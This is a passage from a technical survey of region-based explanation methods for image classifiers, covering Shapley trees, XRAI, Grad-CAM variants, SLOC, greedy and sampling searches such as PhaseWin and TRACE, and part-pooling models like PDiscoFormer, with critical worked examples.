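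No formula that gives each region a single number can capture all of this. An analyst can improve on a single number by reporting the leave-one-out and keep-one scores side by side, which takes only 42 runs for 20 regions. These scores are (0, 0.8) for a region of the either-one model and (0.8, 0) for a region of the both-needed model. Adding the Shapley value covers the case where both scores are 0. An analyst can also score pairs of regions with v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), which is −0.8 when either region is enough and 0.8 when the model needs both. However, 20 regions make 190 pairs, and pair scores don't capture interactions among three or more regions.

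### Shapley values on a tree of regions

The number of combinations doubles with every added region, so exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute when an image is divided into many small regions. Sun and colleagues address this with a substitute network. Another approach is to arrange the regions in a tree and calculate with only some of the combinations.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use a tree in which every region splits into two. Let T be the part of the tree under examination and Q the set of regions already visible. The score of pixel i is then

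Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω_i(Q, T₁), if T splits into T₁ and T₂ and i lies in T₁

Ω_i(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|, if T does not split

The calculation starts with Q empty and T equal to the whole image. While it processes one branch, the other branch is either entirely visible or entirely hidden.

Suppose the gull branch splits into head and body, and the background branch splits into waves and shore. The head's score averages its effect in four situations: alone, with the body, with the whole background, and with everything else. Leaving out combinations that contain only the waves or only the shore saves a lot of computation but can change the scores. For example, suppose v is 0.8 when the head is present with the waves, the shore or both, and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are 0.53 for the head and 0.13 each for the waves and the shore. With this tree, the head gets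 0.4 and the waves and shore get 0.2 each.

The tree therefore affects the scores as well as the outlines. An earlier method in the SHAP software library halves rectangles, whatever the image contains. Rashid and colleagues build the tree from the image instead. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

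Small areas of even colour merge early, and areas that look very different join only near the top of the tree. Scoring then starts with the whole image and repeatedly splits the region with the highest total score. Each split takes two runs of the model, and the method stops after a fixed number of runs. Without that limit, splitting every region through five levels to get 32 regions would take 682 runs, and each further level would roughly quadruple that.

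They assume that areas of similar colour tend to matter about equally. A white gull against white surf is an obvious problem for this assumption. The method can still separate the two further down the tree, but it may not get that far because, like DSEG-LIME, it overlooks regions whose evidence for and against the class cancels out.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method on an artificial model whose score is simply the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible, so the correct map is known. The colour tree did better than rectangles at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. This is good evidence that it finds object-shaped regions more efficiently, but weak evidence of how it performs on models that rely on background texture or on combinations of regions. With a ResNet-50 on 574 ImageNet photographs, the results were closer. Rectangles did slightly better when the test restored the highest-scoring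 pixels, and the colour tree did better when the test removed them.

They also measured overlap with hand-drawn object outlines, and argue that this is fair because every method is compared with the same outlines. This argument is unconvincing because a method that follows colour edges will tend to match an object's outline even when the model relies on the background. In their user study, 20 people ranked four kinds of map and put the colour-tree map first in 51% of cases, but this again measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

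### Adding up pixel scores with XRAI

XRAI doesn't remove regions to score them. It computes a score for every pixel from gradients and combines these scores within each region. The pixel scores come from Integrated Gradients:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

Here b is a blank baseline image, and the integral averages the gradient for pixel i as the photograph fades in from the baseline. If a pixel already has the baseline's value, the first factor is zero and so is the score. In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues with a black baseline, the dark centre of a black beetle scored almost zero, while bright background pixels scored highly. XRAI therefore combines a black baseline with a white one.

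It then segments the image six times at different scales, discards segments smaller than 20 pixels, and widens the others by 5 pixels so that they include their own edges. Starting from an empty selection, it repeatedly adds the segment with the highest average score:

gain(s) = (sum of the pixel scores in the new part of s) / (area of the new part of s)

The "new part" is whatever the selection doesn't yet cover. Kapishnikov and colleagues used a variant for their published results that averages over the selection and the segment together. Segments are ranked by the order in which they join. Dividing by area favours small, concentrated evidence. A segment of 100 pixels with a total of 0.2 joins before one of 1,000 pixels with a total of 0.5, so the top-ranked region may not have the largest share of the score.

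*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes XRAI as an addition to Integrated Gradients that makes the map easier to read without changing the underlying attribution. According to *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022), XRAI can use any other method that scores pixels instead of Integrated Gradients. XRAI's faithfulness therefore depends on the pixel scores it starts from, although adding them up can cancel some of their noise.

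For a single baseline, the pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the photograph and its output on the baseline. If the gull and the water are the same size and affect the model symmetrically, each gets 0.4 in both the either-one and both-needed models, as with Shapley values. A negative total can also mislead, because class probabilities compete. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' illustration, adding a dog to a picture of a cat lowers the "cat" output from 1.0 to 0.6, so the dog receives −0.4. The model may treat the dog as evidence against a cat only in the sense that it is evidence for a rival class.

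Grouping pixels into regions made a large difference in the XRAI paper's own tests. Each test started with a blurred photograph, sharpened the highest-ranked areas first, and tracked the correct class's probability against the amount of information restored. For a ResNet-50, the area under this curve was 0.575 for the pixel scores with black and white baselines and 0.749 for XRAI. Part of that gain may arise because a network recognises a connected patch more easily than scattered dots. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than XRAI on the ResNet-50, at 0.760, but XRAI led on Inception by 0.720 to 0.703.

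### Class activation maps

Grad-CAM belongs to a family of methods called class activation maps, which take their regions from the network's own feature maps. The original version worked for networks that have a single layer after the last feature maps. It multiplied each feature map by that layer's weight for the class and added up the results. Grad-CAM extends this to other networks by using gradients. If B^(v) is feature map number v, then

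Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ_v α_v B^(v)), where α_v is the average of ∂f/∂B^(v) over all locations

The method then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image. Each feature map has only one coefficient, α_v, which applies everywhere in the map.

That coefficient caused the failure in the experiment with the disconnected strip. For example, suppose a feature map has two locations, both with activation 1. The later layers use the top location, where the gradient is 1, and have no connection to the bottom one, where the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both locations a score of 0.5. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location, so it gives the top location 1 and the bottom one 0.

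Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer and one linear layer, and its lower half is disconnected. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image isn't black. The proof covers only untrained networks, so they trained a larger VGG-type network to see if the problem persisted.

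They tested it on two sets of 100 images covering the same 100 animal classes. For one set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another from the same class. This puts an animal in the strip that the network can't use but leaves a visible seam. For the other set, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them so that one animal lay mostly in the strip. The table gives the length of the map's vector of scores inside the strip as a percentage of its length over the whole image.

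| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because vector length is the square root of a sum of squares, a perfectly even map would score 49%, even though the strip covers only 24% of the image. Any highlighting of the strip is an error, but Grad-CAM's 22% means that it highlighted the strip much less than the rest of the image, while Eigen-CAM highlighted it slightly more than an even map would.

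Ablation-CAM sets its coefficients by switching off whole feature maps and measuring how much the prediction changes. It performs barely better than Grad-CAM because it also uses one coefficient for each map. Measuring that coefficient more carefully doesn't help when different parts of the map affect the output differently.

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but its maps have the oversized blank area described earlier. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut off the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps, and HiResCAM blanks everything at the level of those rows. This is correct for the feature vectors but may be wrong for pixels in the blanked area that can still affect the five remaining rows.

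Leave-one-out scores and exact Shapley values would be 0 for any region inside the strip, because replacing it never changes the output. Integrated Gradients would also give the strip's pixels 0. But XRAI could still colour part of the strip if a segment crossed the strip's upper edge and scored well because of the pixels above it.

### Fitting one map to many masked images

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores add up to the model's total response. *Soft Local Completeness* (Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) argues that this guarantees very little, because anyone can rescale a map until it adds up correctly, including a flat map that gives every pixel the same score.

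They set a stronger requirement, that the scores in the visible area of any masked copy of the image should add up to the model's response to that copy. In their example, a model's response to an owl photograph is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 for three copies with different areas blacked out. Only a central strip containing the owl is visible in all four pictures. A map that assigns the whole 0.8 to that strip and 0 elsewhere meets the requirement for all four.

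Usually no map can do this. For the either-one model, the gull would need 0.8, the water would need 0.8, and the two together would also have to add up to 0.8. The method, called SLOC, therefore looks for the map a with the smallest errors over a large set M of random masks m:

loss(a) = 1/(2|M|) × Σ_m (v(m) − a·m)² / |m| + two penalties

Here a·m is the sum of the scores in the visible area and |m| is the size of that area. The penalties favour maps that are smooth and have few high scores. Like LIME, the method fits a linear function to the model's responses to masked images, but it needs no superpixels and has no constant term.

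That last difference matters for the gull and the water. If the regions are equal in size, each of the three non-blank pictures appears once, and the penalties are left out, the best fit is 0.6 for each region in the either-one model and 0.2 for each in the both-needed model. The scores therefore differ between the two models, but they add up to 1.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.8. A heat map scaled to its own maximum would hide this difference, because the gull and the water would have the same colour in both cases. The remaining errors of the fit would be more informative, and an analyst could report them alongside the map.

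Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods, but not with LIME or any form of Shapley scoring. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a small vision transformer, SLOC had an insertion score of 66.5 and a deletion score of 12.5. The best results among the other methods were 60.8 and 14.9. A variant of SLOC scored 70.3 and 12.3, but it picks the map with the best insertion and deletion scores for each image, so its results are partly due to that selection. Even the basic version has an advantage on these tests, because it fits its map to the model's responses to masked images, which are also what the tests measure.

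FunnyBirds is a more independent check. It consists of artificial bird pictures from which researchers can remove a part, such as the beak. Its models are trained on pictures with missing parts, so removing one doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. With a ResNet-50, SLOC scored 0.78 overall, compared with 0.73 for the next best method. With a larger vision transformer, its lead shrank to 0.88 against 0.87.

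## Searching for the few regions that carry a decision

Often an analyst doesn't need a score for every region, only the few regions that are enough to produce the output. Search methods look for such a set directly. They divide the image into m regions, choose a function F that measures how well a set of regions explains the output, and try to solve

max F(S) over all sets S of at most k regions

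F usually gives a higher score to a set of regions that supports the output when the other regions are hidden, and many versions also give a higher score to a set whose removal weakens the output. Because F scores whole sets, a search can find regions that matter only in combination. But there are about 150 billion ways to choose ten regions out of 64, so most methods use a shortcut called greedy search.

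### Greedy search and its guarantee

Greedy search starts with an empty set, adds the region that raises F the most, and repeats this until it has k regions. It never removes a region it has added. If it continues until no regions are left, the order of selection ranks every region in the image.

Greedy search can fail badly when regions matter only in combination. Suppose that in the waterbird model that needs both the gull and the water, a patch of sky also adds 0.1 by itself. If the analyst asks for two regions, greedy search picks the sky first, then the gull or the water, which adds nothing without the other. It ends with 0.1, although the gull and the water together would have given 0.8.

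Greedy search can't fail this badly if F is submodular, which means that a region adds less (or at least no more) as the set grows. For any set A contained in a larger set B, and any region i outside B,

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B)

If F also starts at zero and never falls when a region is added, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for k regions. At any step, adding all k regions of the best set to the current set would close the gap in value between the two sets. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of these regions separately sum to at least that gap, so at least one region would close 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e.

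The either-one waterbird model meets the condition because the water adds nothing once the gull is visible. The both-needed model doesn't, because the water adds nothing by itself but adds 0.8 once the gull is visible.

### The four scores in *Less Is More*

Chen and colleagues based their 2024 method on this guarantee. They use an existing saliency map to group grid squares into regions, and black out everything outside the chosen set. Their F is the sum of four scores, each weighted 1 by default.

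The confidence score comes from a separate network trained to estimate its own uncertainty. For K classes, it is 1 − K / Σ(e_c + 1), where e_c is the network's evidence for class c. With 200 bird species and total evidence of 200, the score is 0.5. The score is higher for sets of regions that look like familiar images, whichever class they support.

The effectiveness score is higher for sets of varied regions. It is the sum of the distances between each region's features and those of the most similar other region in the set. A second patch of grey wing therefore contributes only a small distance if the set already has one.

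Consistency and collaboration both compare image features with a target, which is either the features of the whole image or the classifier's weights for a chosen class. Consistency is the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the target and the features of the image with only the set S visible. Collaboration is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the target and the features of the image with S removed. The two scores correspond roughly to sufficiency and necessity, respectively, but they measure features rather than the final prediction.

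The importance of each score depended on the images. On 600 correctly classified bird photographs, consistency and collaboration alone gave an insertion score of 0.718, compared with 0.726 for all four scores. On the Celeb-A face dataset, the same two gave only 0.362, while effectiveness alone, which rewards variety, gave 0.562, close to the 0.575 for all four. Adding face regions in an order chosen for variety restored the model's recognition of the person almost as quickly as using an order chosen partly for its effect on that recognition, although the regions came from a saliency map for that person's identity. A high insertion score on faces is therefore weak evidence that the search found what was special about a region.

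Chen and colleagues compared their method with HSIC-Attribution, whose maps they also used to form their regions. HSIC-Attribution masks the image at random and measures how strongly the output depends on each area. For the birds, the search raised the insertion score from 0.684 to 0.726 and lowered the deletion score from 0.065 to 0.061. The gains on faces were smaller: insertion rose from 0.569 to 0.575 on Celeb-A and by about 0.001 on VGG-Face2.

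Much of the method's performance depended on the saliency map. When Chen and colleagues searched over plain squares instead, the bird insertion score was 0.690 with a 7×7 grid, 0.616 with 10×10 and 0.581 with 14×14. The two finer grids did worse on insertion than HSIC-Attribution without any search, and all three did worse on deletion. Finer grids would be expected to do worse if small squares matter mainly in combination, because greedy search evaluates them one at a time.

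### Searching for the cause of a wrong prediction

Search has a clearer advantage on images that the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues took 400 misclassified bird photographs, set the correct species as the target, and revealed regions in the order the search found them. They recorded the model's highest confidence in the correct species. They interpret the regions still hidden when confidence peaked as the cause of the error.

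The table shows the average highest confidence after searching different shares of the image, along with the insertion score.

| Method | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole image | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.171 | 0.209 | 0.225 | 0.249 | 0.145 |
| Search, regions from HSIC map | 0.243 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.177 |
| Search, 10×10 squares | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.491 | 0.524 | 0.152 |
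| Search, 12×12 squares | 0.167 | 0.382 | 0.499 | 0.547 | 0.125 |

Chen and colleagues report the rise from 0.249 to 0.451 as an 81.0% gain. They give the insertion gain as 18.4%, but the scores in their table differ by 22.5%. On three other networks, the gain in highest confidence ranged from 23.4% to 84.2%.

Highest confidence is a generous measure because it records only the peak reached as regions are added. A search over 144 squares produces many more partial images than one over 25 regions, so it has more chances to reach a high value. The 12×12 squares gave the highest peak in the table but a lower insertion score than HSIC-Attribution, so the extra confidence appeared late and may not have lasted.

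It is also unclear how far the hidden regions explain the error. If hiding a dark branch raises the model's confidence in the correct species, the branch was holding that confidence down, at least compared with a black fill. But hiding other regions might have raised it just as much. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran greedy searches for both the model's wrong label and the correct label on the same 2,000 misclassified ImageNet photographs, using CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images with text. The highest confidence reached averaged 0.893 for the wrong label and 0.743 for the correct one. The latter was about twice the 0.362 reached by HSIC-Attribution.

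Most of these photographs evidently contain a set of regions that supports the correct label well, even though the model rejects that label for the full image. This helps with debugging because it suggests that the model can recognise the object but something else outweighs it. However, a search that finds strong support for two competing labels in the same photograph doesn't show which evidence decided the original output. To find out, an analyst should start with the label the model chose and check whether removing its supporting regions changes the prediction.

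### Does the guarantee apply?

Chen and colleagues prove that their F is submodular, but the proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that every added region contributes to the interpretation, and that each region is so small that a linear approximation captures its effect. Each region's effect is then close to zero, and the differences in gain for confidence, consistency and collaboration nearly disappear, so only effectiveness provides the diminishing returns.

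In the bird experiments, however, each region covered 4% of the image, which is enough to hide a beak. The experiment on wrong predictions also relies on regions that lower the correct label's score, contrary to the assumption that every region contributes. Even the effectiveness score can fall when a region is added. For example, two regions with unrelated features, at a distance of 1, score 2 in total. Adding a near-copy of one of them lowers the total to about 1, because the copy and its original each contribute almost nothing.

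In later work, Chen and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found large interactions between regions. Adding a single region sometimes changed the model's output by more than 0.5, and this was more common in larger models trained on web-scale data. In ImageBind, a large model that handles several types of input, falls of that size were more common on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. Such a fall breaks the requirement that F never decreases, at least for the part of F that follows the output.

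In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar search to train models to rely on the same regions after an image is flipped or rotated. Ruoyu Chen, a joint first author, was also the lead author of the 2024 method. They no longer rely on the guarantee, because the score depends on a network's nonlinear responses and they don't assume it is strictly submodular for every model and image. They describe the search as only inspired by submodular optimisation.

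Gu and colleagues go further and prove that a common form of the score can't be submodular except in a trivial case. The score gives equal weight to keeping and removing a set:

F(S) = v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S)

Here v and N are defined as in the previous section. With this formula, a region's gain is the same whether it joins first or last, namely v(i) plus v(N) minus v(N without i). If the formula had diminishing returns, the gains in between could be no larger than the first and no smaller than the last, so all of them would be equal. Each region would then have a fixed value regardless of which others are visible, and the analyst could sort the regions by their individual scores.

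The table shows the gains from adding three interchangeable regions one after another, for models that reach 0.8 when they have enough of them.

| What the model needs | Gains when F only tests keeping | Gains when F tests keeping and removing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one region | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0.8 |
| Any two regions | 0, 0.8, 0 | 0, 1.6, 0 |
| All three regions | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.8, 0, 0.8 |

Only the first model has diminishing returns, and only when F measures just the effect of keeping regions. Once F also measures the effect of removing them, the first model's last region adds 0.8, because its output changes only when all three regions are removed. The combined score also gives the first and third models identical gains, although one region is sufficient for the first model and useless alone for the third.

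The proof doesn't strictly apply to the 2024 method, whose F includes two more scores, or to later versions with unequal weights. But it removes the usual reason for expecting greedy search to reach at least 63% of the best set's score. Gu and colleagues conclude only that the success of greedy search needs another explanation, not that the search works badly in practice.

### The cost of an ordering, and LiMA

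To rank m regions, greedy search evaluates m candidates in the first step, m − 1 in the second, and so on, for a total of m(m + 1)/2. Ranking 50 regions takes 1,275 evaluations, and ranking 100 takes 5,050. Finding only the first ten of 50 regions takes 455. If the score is based on both keeping and removing regions, each candidate needs two runs of the model, so ranking 100 regions takes 10,100 runs.

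Chen and colleagues developed LiMA, a faster successor to the 2024 method. It searches from both ends of the ranking. At each step, it adds the best candidate to the front, shortlists the weakest ones, and places one of these at the back. By their formula, 50 regions and a shortlist of eight require 797 evaluations. They report that LiMA was 1.6 times faster than ordinary greedy search.

LiMA also replaces the saliency map with superpixels or regions from Segment Anything, so errors in another method's map no longer carry over. It weights consistency at 20, collaboration at 5, confidence at 0.05 and effectiveness at 0.01, so F now mostly tests the effect of keeping and removing regions. Across eight models and six datasets, which included medical images and audio, Chen and colleagues report average improvements of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion. On wrong predictions, the highest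 confidence was on average 86.1% above that of the best competing methods.

The coloured map that LiMA makes from its ranking can mislead. The first region gets a fixed base value, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the absolute change in the sum of the consistency and collaboration scores when it was added. Suppose we add an irrelevant patch of sky to the either-one waterbird model as a third region, and use v in place of the feature similarities. The gull gets the base value and the water gets 0.8 less. Adding the sky changes nothing, so it gets the same value as the water, even though the water alone is enough to support the prediction. Showing the ranking with the score after each step would reveal the difference.

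### Object detectors and PhaseWin

Visual Precision Search, a 2025 method by several of the same researchers, applies greedy search to object detectors. A detector outputs a box as well as a label, so the score has to reflect what the object is and where it is. The score is the sum of how well the chosen regions preserve the detection and how much removing them damages it.

Gu and colleagues include this method in their comparison as "Greedy" and test it on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words. With 100 regions on correctly detected COCO objects, its insertion score was 0.546, compared with 0.441 for RISE and 0.244 for Grad-CAM. Its lead in deletion was much smaller (0.038 against 0.040 for RISE). For objects that the detector missed completely, its insertion score was still higher than RISE's (0.210 against 0.154). These cases are especially useful for debugging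 because there is no box on the original image for an analyst to examine.

PhaseWin is a faster version of the same kind of search. Each phase works as follows:

1. Evaluate every remaining region and add the one with the largest gain.
2. Compare the other gains with this one. Keep the high ones for the current phase, defer the middling ones, and drop the very low ones.
3. Re-evaluate only the most promising regions, in a small window, and add those that still have a high gain. The method sometimes delays a region so that others can go first.
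4. Start a new phase when the gains become too small compared with the best recent one.

This saves time because many candidates that look weak at one step remain weak at the next. Across nine comparisons on image classification, PhaseWin reached 92.5% of the greedy search's insertion score on average and used 955 runs instead of 1,745. On COCO with Grounding DINO and 50 regions, it used 537 runs instead of 2,549, and the insertion score fell from 0.520 to 0.479. With Florence-2, another detector, it used 2,184 runs instead of 2,548. On an example image, the Florence-2 score rose faster as more regions were added, so early gains were a poor guide to later ones.

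In the detection experiments on COCO, going from 50 to 100 regions raised PhaseWin's average from 537 to 2,853 runs, a factor of 5.3, while the number of runs for greedy search only about quadrupled. The other two detection datasets show similar jumps. These results don't support Gu and colleagues' claim to have confirmed that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions. The experiments with more regions also used a wider window and a stricter stopping rule, which probably explains part of the increase, but PhaseWin's advantage over greedy search still shrank as the number of regions grew.

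PhaseWin's theoretical guarantee assumes that the first region chosen from an object brings a large gain and that later regions from the same object bring only small ones. This conflicts with the keep-and-remove score, under which a region has the same gain whether it is added first or last. If a gull covers several regions, its head can't bring a large gain when chosen first and a small one when chosen last. The assumption can hold exactly only if every object is a single region, but then the number of objects grows with the number of regions and the promised saving disappears. A score that only tests keeping regions could satisfy the assumption, but the PhaseWin experiments also test removing them. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain PhaseWin's good measured results at moderate numbers of regions.

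### Choosing the whole mask at once

A full ranking is unnecessary if the analyst only wants ten regions, and the best ten needn't be the first ten in a greedy ranking. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore search for a mask of exactly k regions. Their method, TRACE, works by repeated sampling:

1. Give every region the same chance of selection.
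2. Draw many masks with k regions each, and run the model once on each mask.
3. Keep the best-scoring masks and count how often each region appears in them.
4. Raise the chances of the frequent regions, but leave the others some chance.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best mask found.

In the example with the gull, the water and the sky, TRACE could sample the gull and the water together and find their joint score of 0.8, even though neither helps alone. It may not find the best mask, and repeated runs can give different results. The analyst also has to choose k in advance, and a poor choice can leave out necessary evidence or force irrelevant regions into the mask.

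A second method, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, tests the groups one by one, and then tests pairs of the best ones. It gives greedy search or PhaseWin a better starting point, but its groups can combine parts of an object with background.

When Gu and colleagues used a TRACE mask to start a greedy search on CLIP ViT-L/14, the insertion score rose from 0.843 to 0.868 with fewer model runs. On a ResNet-101, insertion rose only from 0.841 to 0.848, and the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. The trade-off was stronger on CLIP RN101, where insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. TRACE scored its masks only on how well they preserved the output, so the scoring did not favor regions whose removal would damage it.

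They also tried to correct two models' wrong answers on the RePOPE benchmark, which asks whether an object is present in an image. Showing the models only the regions in a single TRACE mask corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. IGOS++, the best method without search, corrected 196 and 211, even though it could try every step of a full ranking.

These corrections show that a small change to the visible image can reverse most of the errors. They are weaker evidence of what caused the errors, because the search uses the correct answer to find a mask that produces it. If a model outputs "yes" for an absent object, hiding much of the picture may change the output to "no", even if the hidden regions didn't cause the mistake.

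### Optimising the test

Search methods have an advantage on the insertion and deletion tests. Greedy search chooses each region largely for how much it raises the output, which the insertion score also measures. If F also measures the effect of removing regions, the search optimises something close to the deletion score too. In the TRACE results, for example, a search that tested only the effect of keeping regions improved the insertion score but worsened the deletion score.

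The PhaseWin paper more or less accepts this. It says greedy search succeeds because insertion rewards recovering the output early, which is what each greedy step directly tries to do. The paper's μ-fidelity results suggest that the advantage doesn't carry over to every test. This metric checks whether the total attribution of random groups of regions matches the drop in output when those groups are removed. On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scored 0.174 and plain gradients 0.188, although greedy search had almost twice the insertion score (0.824 against 0.440). The comparison may be somewhat unfair to search methods, because they produce an order and μ-fidelity also depends on the size of each attribution. On CLIP RN101, greedy search scored slightly higher than gradients, but IGOS++ beat both.

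The best reply comes from the TRACE paper, where Gu and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation has to identify regions that affect the model's output, and that changing the image is the way to test this. On this view, a method that searches directly for such regions is doing what an explanation should do, so a high score is the expected result and no reason for suspicion.

If the model keeps its label when only ten regions are visible and the rest are filled in, those ten regions are sufficient under that fill, however the analyst found them. The result is less convincing as evidence that one method is more faithful than another. A search that tries thousands of masked images can also exploit the model's odd reactions to black shapes, and a test with the same fill will give the resulting regions a high score. An analyst can check for this by keeping the same regions and repeating the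 test with a fill that the search never used.

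## Models that pool learned regions, and what leaks into them

Some models learn their own regions during training and base every prediction on them. The explanation is then part of the model's calculation, so nobody has to remove regions or search for them afterwards. In most of these models, though, the regions are areas of a feature map, which the backbone (the pretrained network that turns an image into features) computes from the whole image. The numbers in the explanation therefore describe feature vectors, and applying them to the pixels underneath requires a further assumption.

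### How PDiscoFormer builds its parts

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, set out how their model learns object parts from class labels alone. The user chooses the number of parts K, and the model learns one prototype, a reference vector, for each part and one more for the background. For a single image, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The backbone, a vision transformer called DINOv2, produces a patch token z_i for each of the N small squares in the image.
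2. The prototypes p_1 to p_(K+1) compete for each token. Prototype k gets the share a_k(i) = exp(−‖z_i − p_k‖² + γ_k) / Σ_l exp(−‖z_i − p_l‖² + γ_l), where each γ is random noise that helps the model learn clear-cut assignments.
3. The model pools the tokens of each part: v_k = (1/N) Σ_i a_k(i) z_i.
4. It normalises v_k, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned offset b_k, both specific to that part. Call the result u_k.
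5. One linear classifier W scores every part except the background: y_k = W u_k.
6. The final class scores are the plain average of the part scores: y = (1/K) Σ_k y_k.

Suppose a token's squared distance is 1 from the "head" prototype, 2 from "wing" and 5 from "background". Ignoring the noise, 72% of the token goes to the head, 27% to the wing and 1% to the background. These names are for convenience. The model only numbers its parts, so a person has to look at the maps to see what each one covers.

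During training, the model randomly drops whole part vectors so that it can't rely on just one informative part. This makes the parts more useful, but it may also encourage leakage, because a part vector that contains information about the whole bird can make up for the ones that are dropped.

Several penalties shape the parts. Earlier methods pushed each part to be small and compact, which suits a beak better than a snake's body or a flower's petals. PDiscoFormer instead penalises total variation, which is how much a part's map changes between neighbouring squares. A part can then be large or in several pieces, as long as it isn't speckled. On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the model with 16 parts reached 88.7% accuracy. Without the total variation penalty, accuracy fell to 80.2%.

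PDiscoFormer's parts also matched bird anatomy better than those of its predecessor, PDiscoNet. With the same backbone, PDiscoFormer scored 55.8 and PDiscoNet 43.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with labelled body points. This score measures where the parts lie, not where the information in their vectors comes from.

One result for PDiscoNet shows that high accuracy doesn't require well-placed parts. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, PDiscoNet with the DINOv2 backbone and four parts classified 95.5% of the images correctly, although its parts together had an overlap of only 2% with the labelled foreground. Leaves and surroundings may help to identify a flower, but tokens outside the flower may also have contained information about it. PDiscoFormer's parts overlapped the foreground by 73%, and its accuracy was 99.5%.

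### Weights and contributions

A common way to display a pooling model is to colour each region by its weight. This can give the wrong ranking even when the model is very simple. Suppose region r has the vector f_r and the weight q_r, and w is the classifier's weight vector for one class. Then

class score = w · (Σ_r q_r f_r) = Σ_r q_r × (w · f_r)

Region r's contribution to the total score is its weight times its own class score, q_r × (w · f_r). Suppose that in a photograph of a gull over the sea, the gull has a weight of 0.7 and a class score of 0.1 for "waterbird", and the sea has a weight of 0.3 and a class score of 2.0. The gull contributes 0.07 and the sea 0.60. The sea supplies about 90% of the total, but a map of the weights would colour the gull more than twice as strongly.

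A contribution can also be negative, in which case a large weight means the region counts heavily against the class. A model with a single set of weights has the same map for every class, so the map can't explain why the model predicted "waterbird" rather than "landbird". For that, an analyst needs the difference between a region's contributions to the two classes. If the sea also scored 2.0 for "landbird", it would add 0.60 to both classes and have no effect on which one scored higher.

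PDiscoFormer gives every part the same weight in the final average, so its coloured part maps don't show how important each part is. Part k's contribution to a class is that class's entry in y_k divided by K. This contribution includes a constant, because the offset b_k adds W b_k to the part's scores in every image, even when the part is hidden. To isolate what is specific to one image, an analyst could subtract W b_k from the scores before dividing by K.

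This split is exact because the last step is linear. If a model passes the pooled vector through further nonlinear layers, the regions interact, and the analyst must again divide credit among regions that matter in combination.

### Other ways to pool

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, select whole locations instead of forming parts. Their backbone is a convolutional network that produces a 7×7 grid of feature vectors f_i. A learned vector u gives each location a number, which the method caps at zero before turning the results into weights:

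ℓ_i = min(u · f_i, 0), q_i = exp(θℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(θℓ_j)

Here θ is a setting that controls how sharply the weights differ. All locations that reach the cap share the highest weight. After training, the model keeps only those locations and averages their vectors. The number of selected locations can therefore vary between images, which makes sense because a dog may fill the frame or stand in a corner.

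The module reduced accuracy only slightly. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the best version reached 82.7%, compared with 83.6% for the same network without the module. In a study, 62 volunteers preferred its maps to those of Grad-CAM in 71% of comparisons and chose Grad-CAM in 14%. The question was which system behaved more reasonably, so the answers measure plausibility.

Baumhauer and colleagues argue that learned explanations of this kind are faithful by construction. This is true of the feature vectors, because a dropped vector never reaches the classifier. But the method uses late masking, so a selected vector may already contain information from the area around it. They mention the more cautious option of drawing each selected location over its full receptive field, but they draw it only over its own square.

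They also report a failure of L2X, an older method, that shows why hard selection matters. L2X selects patches of the input image and trains with soft weights, which leave some of every patch visible. On photographs of cats and dogs, it reached 96% accuracy with the soft weights but only 50%, which is chance, when it had to use only the eight patches it ranked highest. Those patches evidently weren't enough for the classifier, so the soft version must have used something else.

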